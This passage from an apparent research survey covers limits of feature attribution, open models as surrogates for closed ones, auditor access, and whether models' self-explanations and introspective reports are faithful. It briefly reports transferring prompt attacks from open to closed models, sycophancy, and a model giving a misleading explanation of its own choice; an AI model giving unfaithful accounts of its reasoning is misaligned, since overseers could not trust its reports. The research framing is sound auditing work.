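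The pixel-level result also depends on what the explainer assumes beforehand. The support entropy is large because every set of k pixels counts as equally likely, including sets scattered across the whole image. If the explainer knew that the relevant region was a rectangle, a 100-by-100 image would have about 25 million candidate regions, and identifying the right one would take only about 25 bits. Super-pixels encode a weaker assumption, that neighbouring pixels with similar colours matter together.

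Karakaya and Ercetin suggest that language models have the same problem, because splitting a text into more tokens gives a masking explainer more subsets to explore. They leave the experiments to later work.

### When exact attributions don't answer the question

More queries bring KernelSHAP closer to the exact Shapley values. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a person can infer about the model from the exact values. Their explanation target is how the model behaves when one feature changes within a small range around the actual input. For the bank, this could be whether a slightly higher income would improve an applicant's chances.

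The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

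For example, suppose an applicant has an income of 50,000 and the reference applicant has an income of 20,000. Two models use only income, and both give the applicant a 0.6 probability of approval and the reference applicant 0.4. In the first model, the probability rises steadily with income and reaches 0.7 at 55,000. In the second, it peaks at 45,000 and falls to 0.5 by 55,000. Income has an attribution of 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2 in both models, but a raise to 55,000 would increase the applicant's probability of approval in the first and decrease it in the second.

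Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours that one might want to distinguish. They keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and adjust it further away until the attribution has whatever value they like. It follows that any test that uses only the attributions satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when the model doesn't. Each is calculated for the model on which it is lowest. Deciding by coin toss whether to report the behaviour also gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to one.

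The theorem requires a set of possible models rich enough to allow the adjustment, and a baseline that includes inputs outside the small range. The first condition is true for neural networks of reasonable size but not for linear models, where these attributions do reveal the local behaviour. The result concerns the worst case, and a trained network might be much easier to explain than the constructed pairs, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study the family f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a range of baselines, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least 28% of the time.

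They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. The explanation methods had two tasks: to tell whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient did much better on some of the tabular tasks, as did a version of LIME that perturbs features slightly instead of hiding them. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing. The networks for tabular data may have been smoother, but a user can't know in advance which case applies.

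*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attribution to single features fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing effects to groups instead. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for giving no clear suggestions on what to do next. This seems unfair, because they recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then querying the model for that.

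### Asking the model directly

The experiments include an example of this advice. Bilodeau and colleagues found the correct answers for scoring by changing one feature to 20 nearby values and looking at the outputs. Doing this for ten features takes 200 queries. Their SHAP computation for tabular data used 100 background samples and 500 subsets of features, which is about 50,000 queries if each combination takes one. Its results were mostly no better than chance.

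Explainers need many more direct queries when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels that might contain a watermark, and ask whether changing them by up to 5% can raise the output by 1%. They assume that the output never changes by more than the largest change in any pixel. Detecting such an effect over 90% of the time can take about 22 million random queries. They state that about 20,000 are enough, but their proof assumes that a full cube of detectable points surrounds the point of greatest effect. If that point is in a corner of the allowed region, only 1/1,024 of the cube lies inside. A regular grid with three values per pixel always detects the effect because its points are close enough together. It takes three queries for one pixel and 3^10 = 59,049 for ten.

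The grid works because the output can't change too quickly between neighbouring points. With yes-or-no fields there may be no such guarantee. Suppose a loan model follows the one-line rule about missed payments on all but one of N possible applications, and the explainer has no hint about which one is the exception. Until a query reaches it, every answer agrees with the rule, so the answers can't guide the search. If the explainer makes q different queries, the probability that they include the exception is

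P(found) = q / N.

On a form with thirty fields, N is about 1.07 billion. A million queries would find the exception less than 0.1% of the time, and a 50% chance of finding it requires 537 million. If the model deviated on one application in a thousand, 3,000 random queries would find a deviation 95% of the time.

By the counting bound for yes-or-no answers, thirty queries could be enough to distinguish 2^30 models, but only if each query splits the remaining candidates in half. Here each query can eliminate only one candidate. Missing the exception has almost no effect on average fidelity, but the exception could be exactly what an auditor is looking for. LIME and KernelSHAP are in a worse position than the blind search because they query only altered copies of one application. If none of those copies is the exceptional application, they cannot find it, however many masks they use.

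## Explaining a closed model by measuring an open one

An engineer can learn how a model behaves by querying it, but needs its activations or weights to learn how it computes its answers. If the bank rents its loan model from a company that keeps both private, the bank's engineers have only an interface that returns text or, at best, log-probabilities. They could instead study an open model, whose weights anyone can download, as a surrogate for the closed one, assuming that the two work similarly.

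Measurements on a surrogate count as prior knowledge about the closed model, and their value depends on how similar the two models are. (An explainer from another model family is in a better position if it receives the explained model's activations.) In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

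The study covers eleven models and had full access to five of them: Llama 3.1-8B and four versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. It queried the other six through interfaces that return the log-probabilities of the 19 most likely next tokens. Three of these six are large Llama models with public weights, so only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are closed. The study leaves out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces return no log-probabilities.

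### Prediction, attribution and mechanism

The main benchmark is BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a question about it with "true" or "false". Chlenski and colleagues summarise the answer to prompt x by its log-odds:

ℓ(x) = log P(true | x) − log P(false | x).

Log-odds of 0 mean that the two answers are equally likely, and log-odds of 2.2 mean that "true" is nine times as likely as "false". The number also has a geometric meaning inside the network. If z is the final activation, after rescaling, each token t has a fixed vector u(t) such that log P(t | x) = z·u(t) − C, where C is the same for every token. The constant cancels in the subtraction, leaving

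ℓ(x) = z·v, where v = u(true) − u(false).

An interface that returns two log-probabilities shows where a hidden activation lies along one direction in a space with thousands of dimensions.

To find out which sentences matter, Chlenski and colleagues delete them one at a time. The attribution of sentence i is the change in log-odds:

Δℓᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i).

A prompt with N sentences takes N + 1 queries. Deleting a sentence moves the network's final activation by some vector Δz, and that sentence's attribution is Δz·v. Even a large movement at right angles to v has no effect on the answer.

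Surrogate fidelity is how well a measurement on the surrogate S predicts a measurement on the target T. Chlenski and colleagues compute it as r², the squared correlation, at several levels:

- Prediction fidelity: F_pred = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T), over all prompts.
- Attribution fidelity: F_attr = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T), over all deleted sentences.
- Mechanistic fidelity: r² between the same internal signal in both models. For attention this is F_attn = r²(α_S, α_T), where α is the attention a model pays to each sentence. Other versions compare the length of Δz, or the cosine of its angle to v.
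- Cross-level fidelity: F_cross = r²(α_S, Δℓ_T), which tests whether an internal signal in the surrogate predicts attributions in the target.

An r² of 0.4 means the best straight-line conversion from one model's numbers to the other's accounts for 40% of the variance. When the target is closed and no internal signal is used, a researcher can compute fidelity only at the prediction and attribution levels. Cross-level fidelity also requires the surrogate's internals, and mechanistic fidelity requires the internals of both models.

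In an invented example, an open model and a closed model read a three-sentence passage about a loan applicant and are asked whether she has had trouble repaying debts. Both answer "true" with log-odds of 6.0.

| Deleted sentence | Open model: log-odds | Open model: attribution | Closed model: log-odds | Closed model: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She missed two loan payments last year." | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
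| "A collection agency contacted her in November." | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| "She has had the same employer since 2015." | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | −0.5 |

The predictions are identical, but r² between the two columns of attributions is 0.01. An engineer who studied the open model would report that the answer depends on the missed payments, but the closed model's answer depends mostly on the collection agency. Four queries to the closed model are enough to find the mistake.

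### Agreement on answers and on reasons

On BoolQ, the median prediction fidelity over all 55 pairs of models was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Prediction fidelity was higher in every pair. For the 30 pairs with an open surrogate and a hosted target, the medians were 0.669 for prediction and 0.404 for attribution.

The closest pair was Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, with 0.956 for prediction and 0.826 for attribution. Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B had 0.795 for prediction and 0.561 for attribution. Models from different families could also make similar predictions. Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4o reached 0.852, slightly more than the 0.838 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The smallest Qwen model was a poor surrogate for all the other models, including the larger Qwens.

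Differences between runs explain almost none of the disagreement. Chlenski and colleagues repeated the experiment five times on every model, and correcting for the noise raised the median attribution fidelity only from 0.451 to 0.455. Missing attributions are a more serious problem. When a hosted model is nearly certain of one answer, the other answer can drop out of the top 19 tokens, which leaves the log-odds undefined. For pairs that include GPT-4.1, only about three-quarters of the deletions could be compared, and the missing ones are those on which a hosted model was most confident.

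Some of the agreement also has nothing to do with what the passage says. For example, deleting the question moves most models away from whatever answer they gave. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled attributions among segments with the same role, position and answers, r² was still 0.175. For passage sentences alone, the median was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after, so the 0.404 is better evidence that the models respond to the same content.

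Two models can give the same answer for different reasons because training rewards the right answer, and when several sentences each support it, the reward doesn't determine which of them the model has to use. In the invented example, either the missed payments or the collection agency is enough to support the answer. A model may also know the answer to a factual question from its training data, in which case deleting the relevant sentence would change little.

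However, the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 overstates how much more models agree on answers than on reasons. Pooled prediction fidelity mixes prompts whose correct answer is "true" with prompts whose correct answer is "false", and two competent models will both give these two groups clearly different log-odds. Suppose each model's log-odds are +6 or −6, depending on the correct answer, plus independent variation with a standard deviation of 2. Then the correlation r between the models' log-odds is 36/(36 + 4) = 0.9 and r² is 0.81, even though neither model's confidence helps predict the other's once the answer is known. Attributions are differences between log-odds, so most of this effect cancels.

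Chlenski and colleagues checked by recomputing both medians on subsets of the prompts:

| Prompts | Prediction | Attribution | Pairs (of 55) with higher prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| Both models correct | 0.883 | 0.586 | 55 |
| Both correct, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
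| Both correct, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

With the correct answer held fixed, the gap narrows or disappears, and it reverses among prompts that both models get right. When two models both correctly answer "true", they are more alike in which sentences affect their answers than in how confident they are. Pooled prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because it ranks the 55 pairs in almost the same order as attribution fidelity does (rank correlation 0.94). However, it doesn't measure the share of a closed model's behaviour that a surrogate explains.

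Attribution fidelity also depends on the size of the deletion. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words, the median fell to 0.168. The drop was about as large between open models, whose outputs are exactly repeatable, so interface noise isn't the cause. A surrogate that identifies the right sentence may not help much in finding the word that matters.

### The access-validity inversion

Attention weights determine how much information each token position takes from the others, and researchers have often used them to judge which parts of an input matter. Reading them requires access to the model's internals. Chlenski and colleagues averaged the weights over all layers and found a median r² of 0.904 between open models, while two other ways of combining the weights gave about 0.86. But the averaged attention in one model predicted the attributions in another with a median r² of 0.002.

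A signal that needs white-box access is stable across models but is a poor guide to what causes the answer, whereas deleting sentences takes only queries and measures the cause directly. This has been called the access-validity inversion. Because of it, an engineer can't conclude that two models work the same way from the fact that their attention patterns are nearly the same.

Some of the contrast comes from how the test works. An attribution can be positive or negative, but attention can't be negative, so it can't show which answer a sentence supports. Averaged attention does better when compared with only the size of the attribution, with an r² of 0.20 over all segments and 0.14 on passage sentences. The comparison also takes attributions as the standard of validity, and attributions are by definition what deletion measures, so no other signal could have done better than deletion.

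Other internal signals did better than attention. On passage sentences, how far a deletion moved the surrogate's final activation predicted the size of another model's attribution with an r² of 0.425. Across all segments, the r² was only 0.108, because deleting part of the system prompt (the standing instructions before the passage) moves the activation a long way but barely changes the answer. This signal requires both white-box access and deletions, so it doesn't clearly belong to either side of the inversion. I would therefore limit the inversion to attention, which is a weaker claim than its name implies.

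### When a surrogate's explanation is reliable

An engineer can't judge from a median over a benchmark whether to trust the surrogate on a particular prompt. Chlenski and colleagues found a useful test that needs only the surrogate. They define the surrogate's support on a prompt as the largest attribution of any sentence in the passage in favour of its own answer. In the invented example, the open model's support is 5.0.

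They ranked the prompts by Qwen-14B's support and compared its attributions with GPT-4o's. The two models agreed on the most important passage sentence for 82% of prompts in the top third and 47% of the rest. An input-only baseline, which picked the sentence sharing the most words with the question, matched GPT-4o on 63% of the top third, where chance would give 29%. The baseline therefore achieves most of the improvement over chance without using any model, but Qwen-14B adds another 19 percentage points. The results were similar for the other five hosted models.

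The surrogate's confidence was not a substitute for measuring how much its answer depended on a particular sentence, because a model can be sure of its answer without relying on any single sentence. Across the six hosted targets, the median match was 57% on the third of prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61% on the others.

The test works mainly for "true" answers, which a passage usually states in one sentence. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, and deleting sentences can't trace the answer to something that isn't there. The surrogate is also least helpful with mistakes it doesn't share. When a hosted model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, their most important sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, even in the top third. An auditor investigating a closed model's mistake would often be in this situation.

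All of these results come from classification tasks, where one or a few numbers can summarise the answer. Open-ended text has no obvious equivalent of log-odds. Chlenski and colleagues also tested three benchmarks besides BoolQ, and attribution fidelity was lower on each, though the scores for tasks with more than two answers aren't directly comparable. The internal signals were attention and movements of the final activation, so the study doesn't show whether learned features or circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) would transfer better.

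### The case for access to the closed model

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) had earlier argued that auditors need white-box access, which means access to a model's weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune it. They also recommended "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data and internal test results. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions, as in the example of the single exceptional loan application. Internal access might provide evidence that a type of failure is absent.

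Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to the user's views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which sycophancy doesn't happen, but one with access to the model's activations could train a classifier on them to tell whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could tell, the model would have little basis for treating the two groups differently. The argument is good when the classifier fails, although failure rules out only what that kind of classifier can extract. But I expect the classifier would usually succeed, because the user stated their politics in the text, and success wouldn't show that the model uses that information.

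The inversion is consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access. They want auditors to see inside the model under audit, whereas Chlenski and colleagues compare signals in one model with attributions in another. Weak transfer from open models makes access to the closed one more valuable. Chlenski and colleagues do show that access isn't enough if the auditor relies on an uninformative signal such as attention, and Casper and colleagues describe current interpretability methods as imperfect.

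Casper and colleagues warn that explanations based on modifying inputs are frequently misleading and can fail to identify causal relationships, while Chlenski and colleagues use such modifications as their causal standard. I think both are right, but about different things to be explained. Deleting a sentence correctly measures the effect of that deletion. The result becomes misleading when used to explain the model's internal reasoning or to predict the effect of a different change.

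An engineer with log-probabilities has little need of a surrogate for targets that deletions measure, because the same N + 1 queries work on the closed model. Measuring the effect of a deletion is much harder when the interface returns only text. At log-odds of 8, the less likely answer appears about once in 3,000 samples, so estimating how a deletion changes the log-odds could take many thousands of queries. A surrogate would be most useful for these text-only models, but Chlenski and colleagues had to exclude them, so its fidelity to them is unknown.

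Surrogates are more reliable when the result can be tested on the closed model. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from optimising a prompt against an open model and then trying it on the closed one. If the attack fails, the auditor finds out at once. A claim about the closed model's internal computation can't be checked this way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it provides evidence about the specific system under audit. Measurements on a surrogate alone don't meet that minimum.

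Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers through an interface that prevents them from copying the parameters, or having them work in secure rooms at the developer's offices. Confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing would back up these measures. An auditor could then measure the closed model's own activations, though designing an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem.

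## Whether a model's own explanations predict its behaviour better than another model's

An engineer who can't see inside a closed model can still ask it to explain itself. The bank's loan model might refuse an application and add, "Two missed payments last year outweigh the steady income." A language model could write that sentence about almost any refused applicant, so the bank needs to know whether it contains information about the loan model in particular. The bank could test this by comparing it with an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. If the loan model's own explanation is more accurate, the model may have privileged access, an advantage over other models in explaining itself. Barez and colleagues list a "privileged access hypothesis" among the core hypotheses of research on model internals.

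### Predicting answers to related questions

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Prompt-edit tests of interpretability tools work similarly, but in this paper the observer has only text.

The questions come from seven datasets, and each has two possible answers. Three datasets are medical (heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence), and three cover income, employee resignation and bank customers. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains questions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

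To find related questions, Mayne and colleagues grouped numerical features into ranges and searched the same dataset for rows that differ from the original in at most two features. They used existing rows because editing one feature at a time, though simpler, can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause at 40 or later. They also required a mix of correct answers among the related rows. The moral dilemmas have no fixed features, so for those they paired scenarios that contain the same kinds of people in different numbers. They sampled 1,000 pairs from each dataset.

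A second language model, the predictor, receives the original question, the explained model's answer to it and the related question. It predicts how the explained model will answer the related question, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

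An NSG of 1 means the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they lower accuracy. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so NSG is about 0.35.

### How much the explanations help

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and averaged the results over five predictors. NSG was positive for every model, from 11% for the smallest Qwen to 36.5% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. It rose steadily with size among the Qwen models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. It varied more between datasets, averaging 42.8% on diabetes and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. On those dilemmas, explanations from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma had an NSG of −30.4%, meaning predictors did better without them.

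The gain also depends on the predictor. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the five, improved by 4.8 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B, the least accurate, improved by 11.9. Much of the improvement came from predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When the explained model kept its original answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. This reduction would account for Qwen3-32B's whole gain if the explained model kept its answer on about 65% of the related questions. If it kept its answer more often than that, the explanations must have made Qwen3-32B worse at predicting real changes. Any argument for the original answer might have the same effect, whether or not it gave the model's actual reasons.

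Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the related question wrong after reading it. This happened for 15.1% of explanations from the smallest Qwen model and about 6–9% of those from the commercial models. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

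These rates may overstate the harm, because they include cases that all five predictors would have got wrong without the explanation. Random variation in the explained model's answers also causes some errors, but not most. A predictor that always named Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, whereas the NSG with the explanations was 35.6%.

### Another model's explanation of the same answer

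Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would help as much as a model's own. They replaced each self-explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. They used up to three of the strongest models in each family. The table gives NSG for both kinds of explanation, with the differences calculated before rounding.

| Family of the explained model | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
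|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |

In every model family, a model's own explanations improved predictions of its behaviour more than another model's did, but the other model's explanations provided 88–95% of the same gain. Predictors' accuracy on related questions is a little over 70% without an explanation, so the difference between the two kinds of explanation is about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points.

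The effect is small enough that the choice of predictors matters. Mayne and colleagues state that they excluded predictors from both the explained model's family and the explainer's, because a predictor might find explanations from its own family easier to use. However, the formula in their appendix excludes only the explainer's family. If the experiment followed the formula, the self-explanation and comparison scores come from different sets of predictors. For a Qwen model, the self-explanation score would omit the weakest predictor, Qwen3-32B, while the comparison score would include it. Judging by the predictors' overall accuracies, this would favour self-explanation by about one point, as much as the whole Qwen advantage. For Gemini models, the self-explanation score would omit the strongest predictor, so the true advantage would be larger than the table shows. The GPT-5 result would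 hardly benefit, so this problem can't explain the advantage in all five families.

The advantage could also come from the reasoning trace that many models write before they answer. A model can copy its reasons from the trace, which the outside explainer never sees. The Gemma 3 models don't write a trace and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, or 0.8 points (0.1 to 1.4) when all four sizes were included. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept an advantage with reasoning switched off, in a test that swapped explanations between the two. The trace therefore isn't the only source. But Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, and an explanation that comes first can serve as a reasoning trace, even for Gemma.

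A model's habits could produce the rest of the advantage. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, and Sonnet's stressed her low salary in an entry-level job despite her age and degree. In the related question, she had a higher degree and more years at the company. GPT-5.2 now predicted she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model's answer when given its own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

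GPT-5.2 could have written its explanation without access to how it had reached that answer. If training had given it a general tendency to associate short tenure with resignation, that tendency could produce both the explanation and the next answer. Sonnet's explanation was less useful for predicting GPT-5.2 because Sonnet, like the other outside models, had explained its own answer, which happened to match GPT-5.2's.

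Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that can't be derived from a model's input-output behaviour. Their comparison doesn't support this, because the outside explainers were given almost none of that behaviour. A fairer test would give Sonnet a few hundred of GPT-5.2's earlier answers and ask it to explain GPT-5.2.

### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had already given the outside model such evidence, in the experiment on which Mayne and colleagues based their comparison. In that experiment, models answered questions about their own hypothetical answers. For example, a model might see a list of animals and have to name the second letter of the word it would have written next. It had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

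Before extra training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six datasets left out of the training. They also fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted it with 36.6%. Since each model predicted itself better than the other did, the results can't be explained by one model simply being better at the task. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

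A model might predict its own behaviour by memorising facts about itself during fine-tuning. To check, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about how the model would answer hypothetically. The changed model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had relied on a memorised description of its old behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

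Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. If a model is asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it could compute the likely word, "Fuji", in its early layers and extract the letter in later ones. This would also explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, since a model can't compute a whole story in one pass through its layers.

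If self-simulation is the mechanism, the advantage comes from having the explained model's weights and running them on nearly the same input. GPT-4o has to infer Llama's behaviour from examples, while Llama can use the network that produces it. A second copy of Llama on another computer would predict the first copy's behaviour equally well, without access to anything that happened inside the first. This kind of privileged access is real, but an engineer gains little from it, because running the model on the question gives the answer directly.

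Models' advantage in predicting themselves disappeared on a task closer to what an auditor might want to know. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would influence an answer. GPT-4o predicted Llama's reactions with 76.5% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for Llama itself.

In a smaller study, *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that models that had not been fine-tuned for self-prediction still predicted themselves better, on average, than other models did (p = 0.021). The study used four tasks with about 800 items in total, including one in which models predicted a particular word of their own replies. A further experiment suggests how a model could learn self-prediction indirectly. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. When they then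 asked what its first word would be, it gave the assigned words more often than before, although the training had included no such questions. The prompt seems to have triggered the same word whether the model was replying or predicting its reply.

### Comparison with a near-identical model

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) object that Binder and colleagues didn't control for how similar the models were. Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does only because GPT-4o is a less similar model. So they tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

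In their grammar experiment, the direct measure of a model's preference between two sentences is the difference in log-probability:

D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The reported preference, R, is a similar difference between the model's two possible answers to a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" For every pair of models A and B, Song and colleagues calculated the correlation between A's reports and B's direct preferences. They tested whether this correlation was higher when A and B were the same model than the similarity of the two models' direct preferences would predict. It wasn't, in either the grammar experiment or a second experiment on choosing the next word.

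This test can't detect self-simulation. Suppose A's reports are its own direct preferences plus unrelated noise. Then

corr(R_A, D_B) = corr(R_A, D_A) × corr(D_A, D_B).

If A's reports correlate at 0.8 with its own preferences, and B's preferences correlate at 0.95 with A's, then A's reports will correlate at 0.76 with B's preferences. That is exactly what similarity predicts, so the test would find no special effect for A even though A's reports come from its own preferences.

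The low correlations are better evidence against self-access. In the grammar experiment, even a model's correlation with itself never exceeded 0.25. The models did well on both measures, so they hadn't misunderstood the questions. But the questions were about English, and a model can judge a sentence correctly without reporting how likely it is to write that sentence. Binder and colleagues trained models to answer questions about their own output, so the two results can both be right.

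### Sampling temperature

The sampling temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked a model to write a sentence and then estimate its own temperature from that sentence. They count a correct estimate as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, since the temperature affects the sentence and the sentence affects the estimate.

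Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that anyone could read the sentence and make the same estimate. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any process an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. This is close to a requirement for usable information, because it compares what two observers can extract with limited computation.

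A repeat of the experiment used two GPT and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always reported a high one when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. In a second experiment, each model judged whether sentences were written at a low temperature (at most 0.5) or a high one (at least 1.5). Models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and did no better than random guessing in either case.

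Temperature is unusually hard for a model to report about itself, because the setting takes effect after the network has computed its probabilities and so leaves no direct trace in the activations. A model could still have an advantage by checking whether it had given low probability to the words in its sentence, which another model would have to estimate. But one short sentence provides little evidence of this kind, and a small advantage is unlikely to show when every judge performs at chance. The experiment is good evidence against trusting a model's report of its temperature, but we can learn little from it about properties that the network does compute.

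### Reports about activations

Some researchers have tested self-access by asking models about their own activations. They sort sentences into two groups by the activations each sentence produces, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new sentences. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with an input-only baseline, a linear classifier trained on the average of the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer). The classifier predicted the labels at least as accurately as Llama did.

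The results were similar when the task was to choose one of three labels for how strongly a model favours a fact from its training over a false claim in the prompt. On one version of the task, Gemma 3 27B labelled its own states with 48% accuracy, while a classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names from the question reached 57%. A powerful enough classifier could in principle recover any such label from the input alone, but these classifiers were about as simple as a classifier can be, so it is hard to argue that the models needed access to their own activations to reach their accuracy.

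Singh and colleagues also set a stricter condition for introspection. A report must come from a representation of the model's own internal state, such as one that marks an answer as a guess, and not just from the state itself. They accept that Binder and colleagues' result is consistent with privileged access, but self-simulation wouldn't meet this condition, because it uses the model's ordinary computation without representing it. The difference may not matter to an engineer who wants accurate predictions, but it matters more when the explanation is meant to describe how the model reached its answer, since a model could predict its next answer perfectly by simulation and still give the wrong reason for it.

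## Explainers trained on a model's internal features and interventions

An engineer with full access to a model can measure facts about its internals and use them to train an explainer. Li and colleagues do this by running a measurement procedure T on the explained model M to answer a question q, then fine-tuning another model to write the same answer. The training loss is

L = −(average over q of log p(T(M, q) | q)),

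where p is the probability that the explainer gives to the reference answer. The explained model's own weights stay fixed. After training, the explainer can answer new questions without anyone running the procedure again.

The explainer can start as a copy of the explained model or as a different model. Li and colleagues define the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that models trained to explain themselves do so more accurately than other models trained on the same task. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the model can use internal variables that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. A copy could explain the model more accurately than other explainers without using any such variables.

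### Three explanation targets

**Feature descriptions.** A single activation usually mixes many properties of the text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" and on little else is well described as "city names". The autoencoders that Li and colleagues use for Llama-3.1-8B have about 131,000 features per layer, for activations with 4,096 entries.

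Li and colleagues score a description with a simulator, a language model that reads the description and a text and predicts how active the feature is at each token. Given the description "city names" and the text "we'll go visit NYC", it might predict 0.1 for "visit" and 0.9 for "NYC". The simulator score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, here multiplied by 100. They formally define the reference answer as the description with the highest simulator score, but for training they used existing descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database. A language model had written those descriptions from examples of texts that activate each feature.

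The explainer's prompt is ordinary text with a gap, such as "At layer 12, ___ encodes". The feature's vector fills the gap, where a word's vector would normally go. If the explainer uses vectors with a different number of dimensions, a projection matrix converts the feature's vector first.

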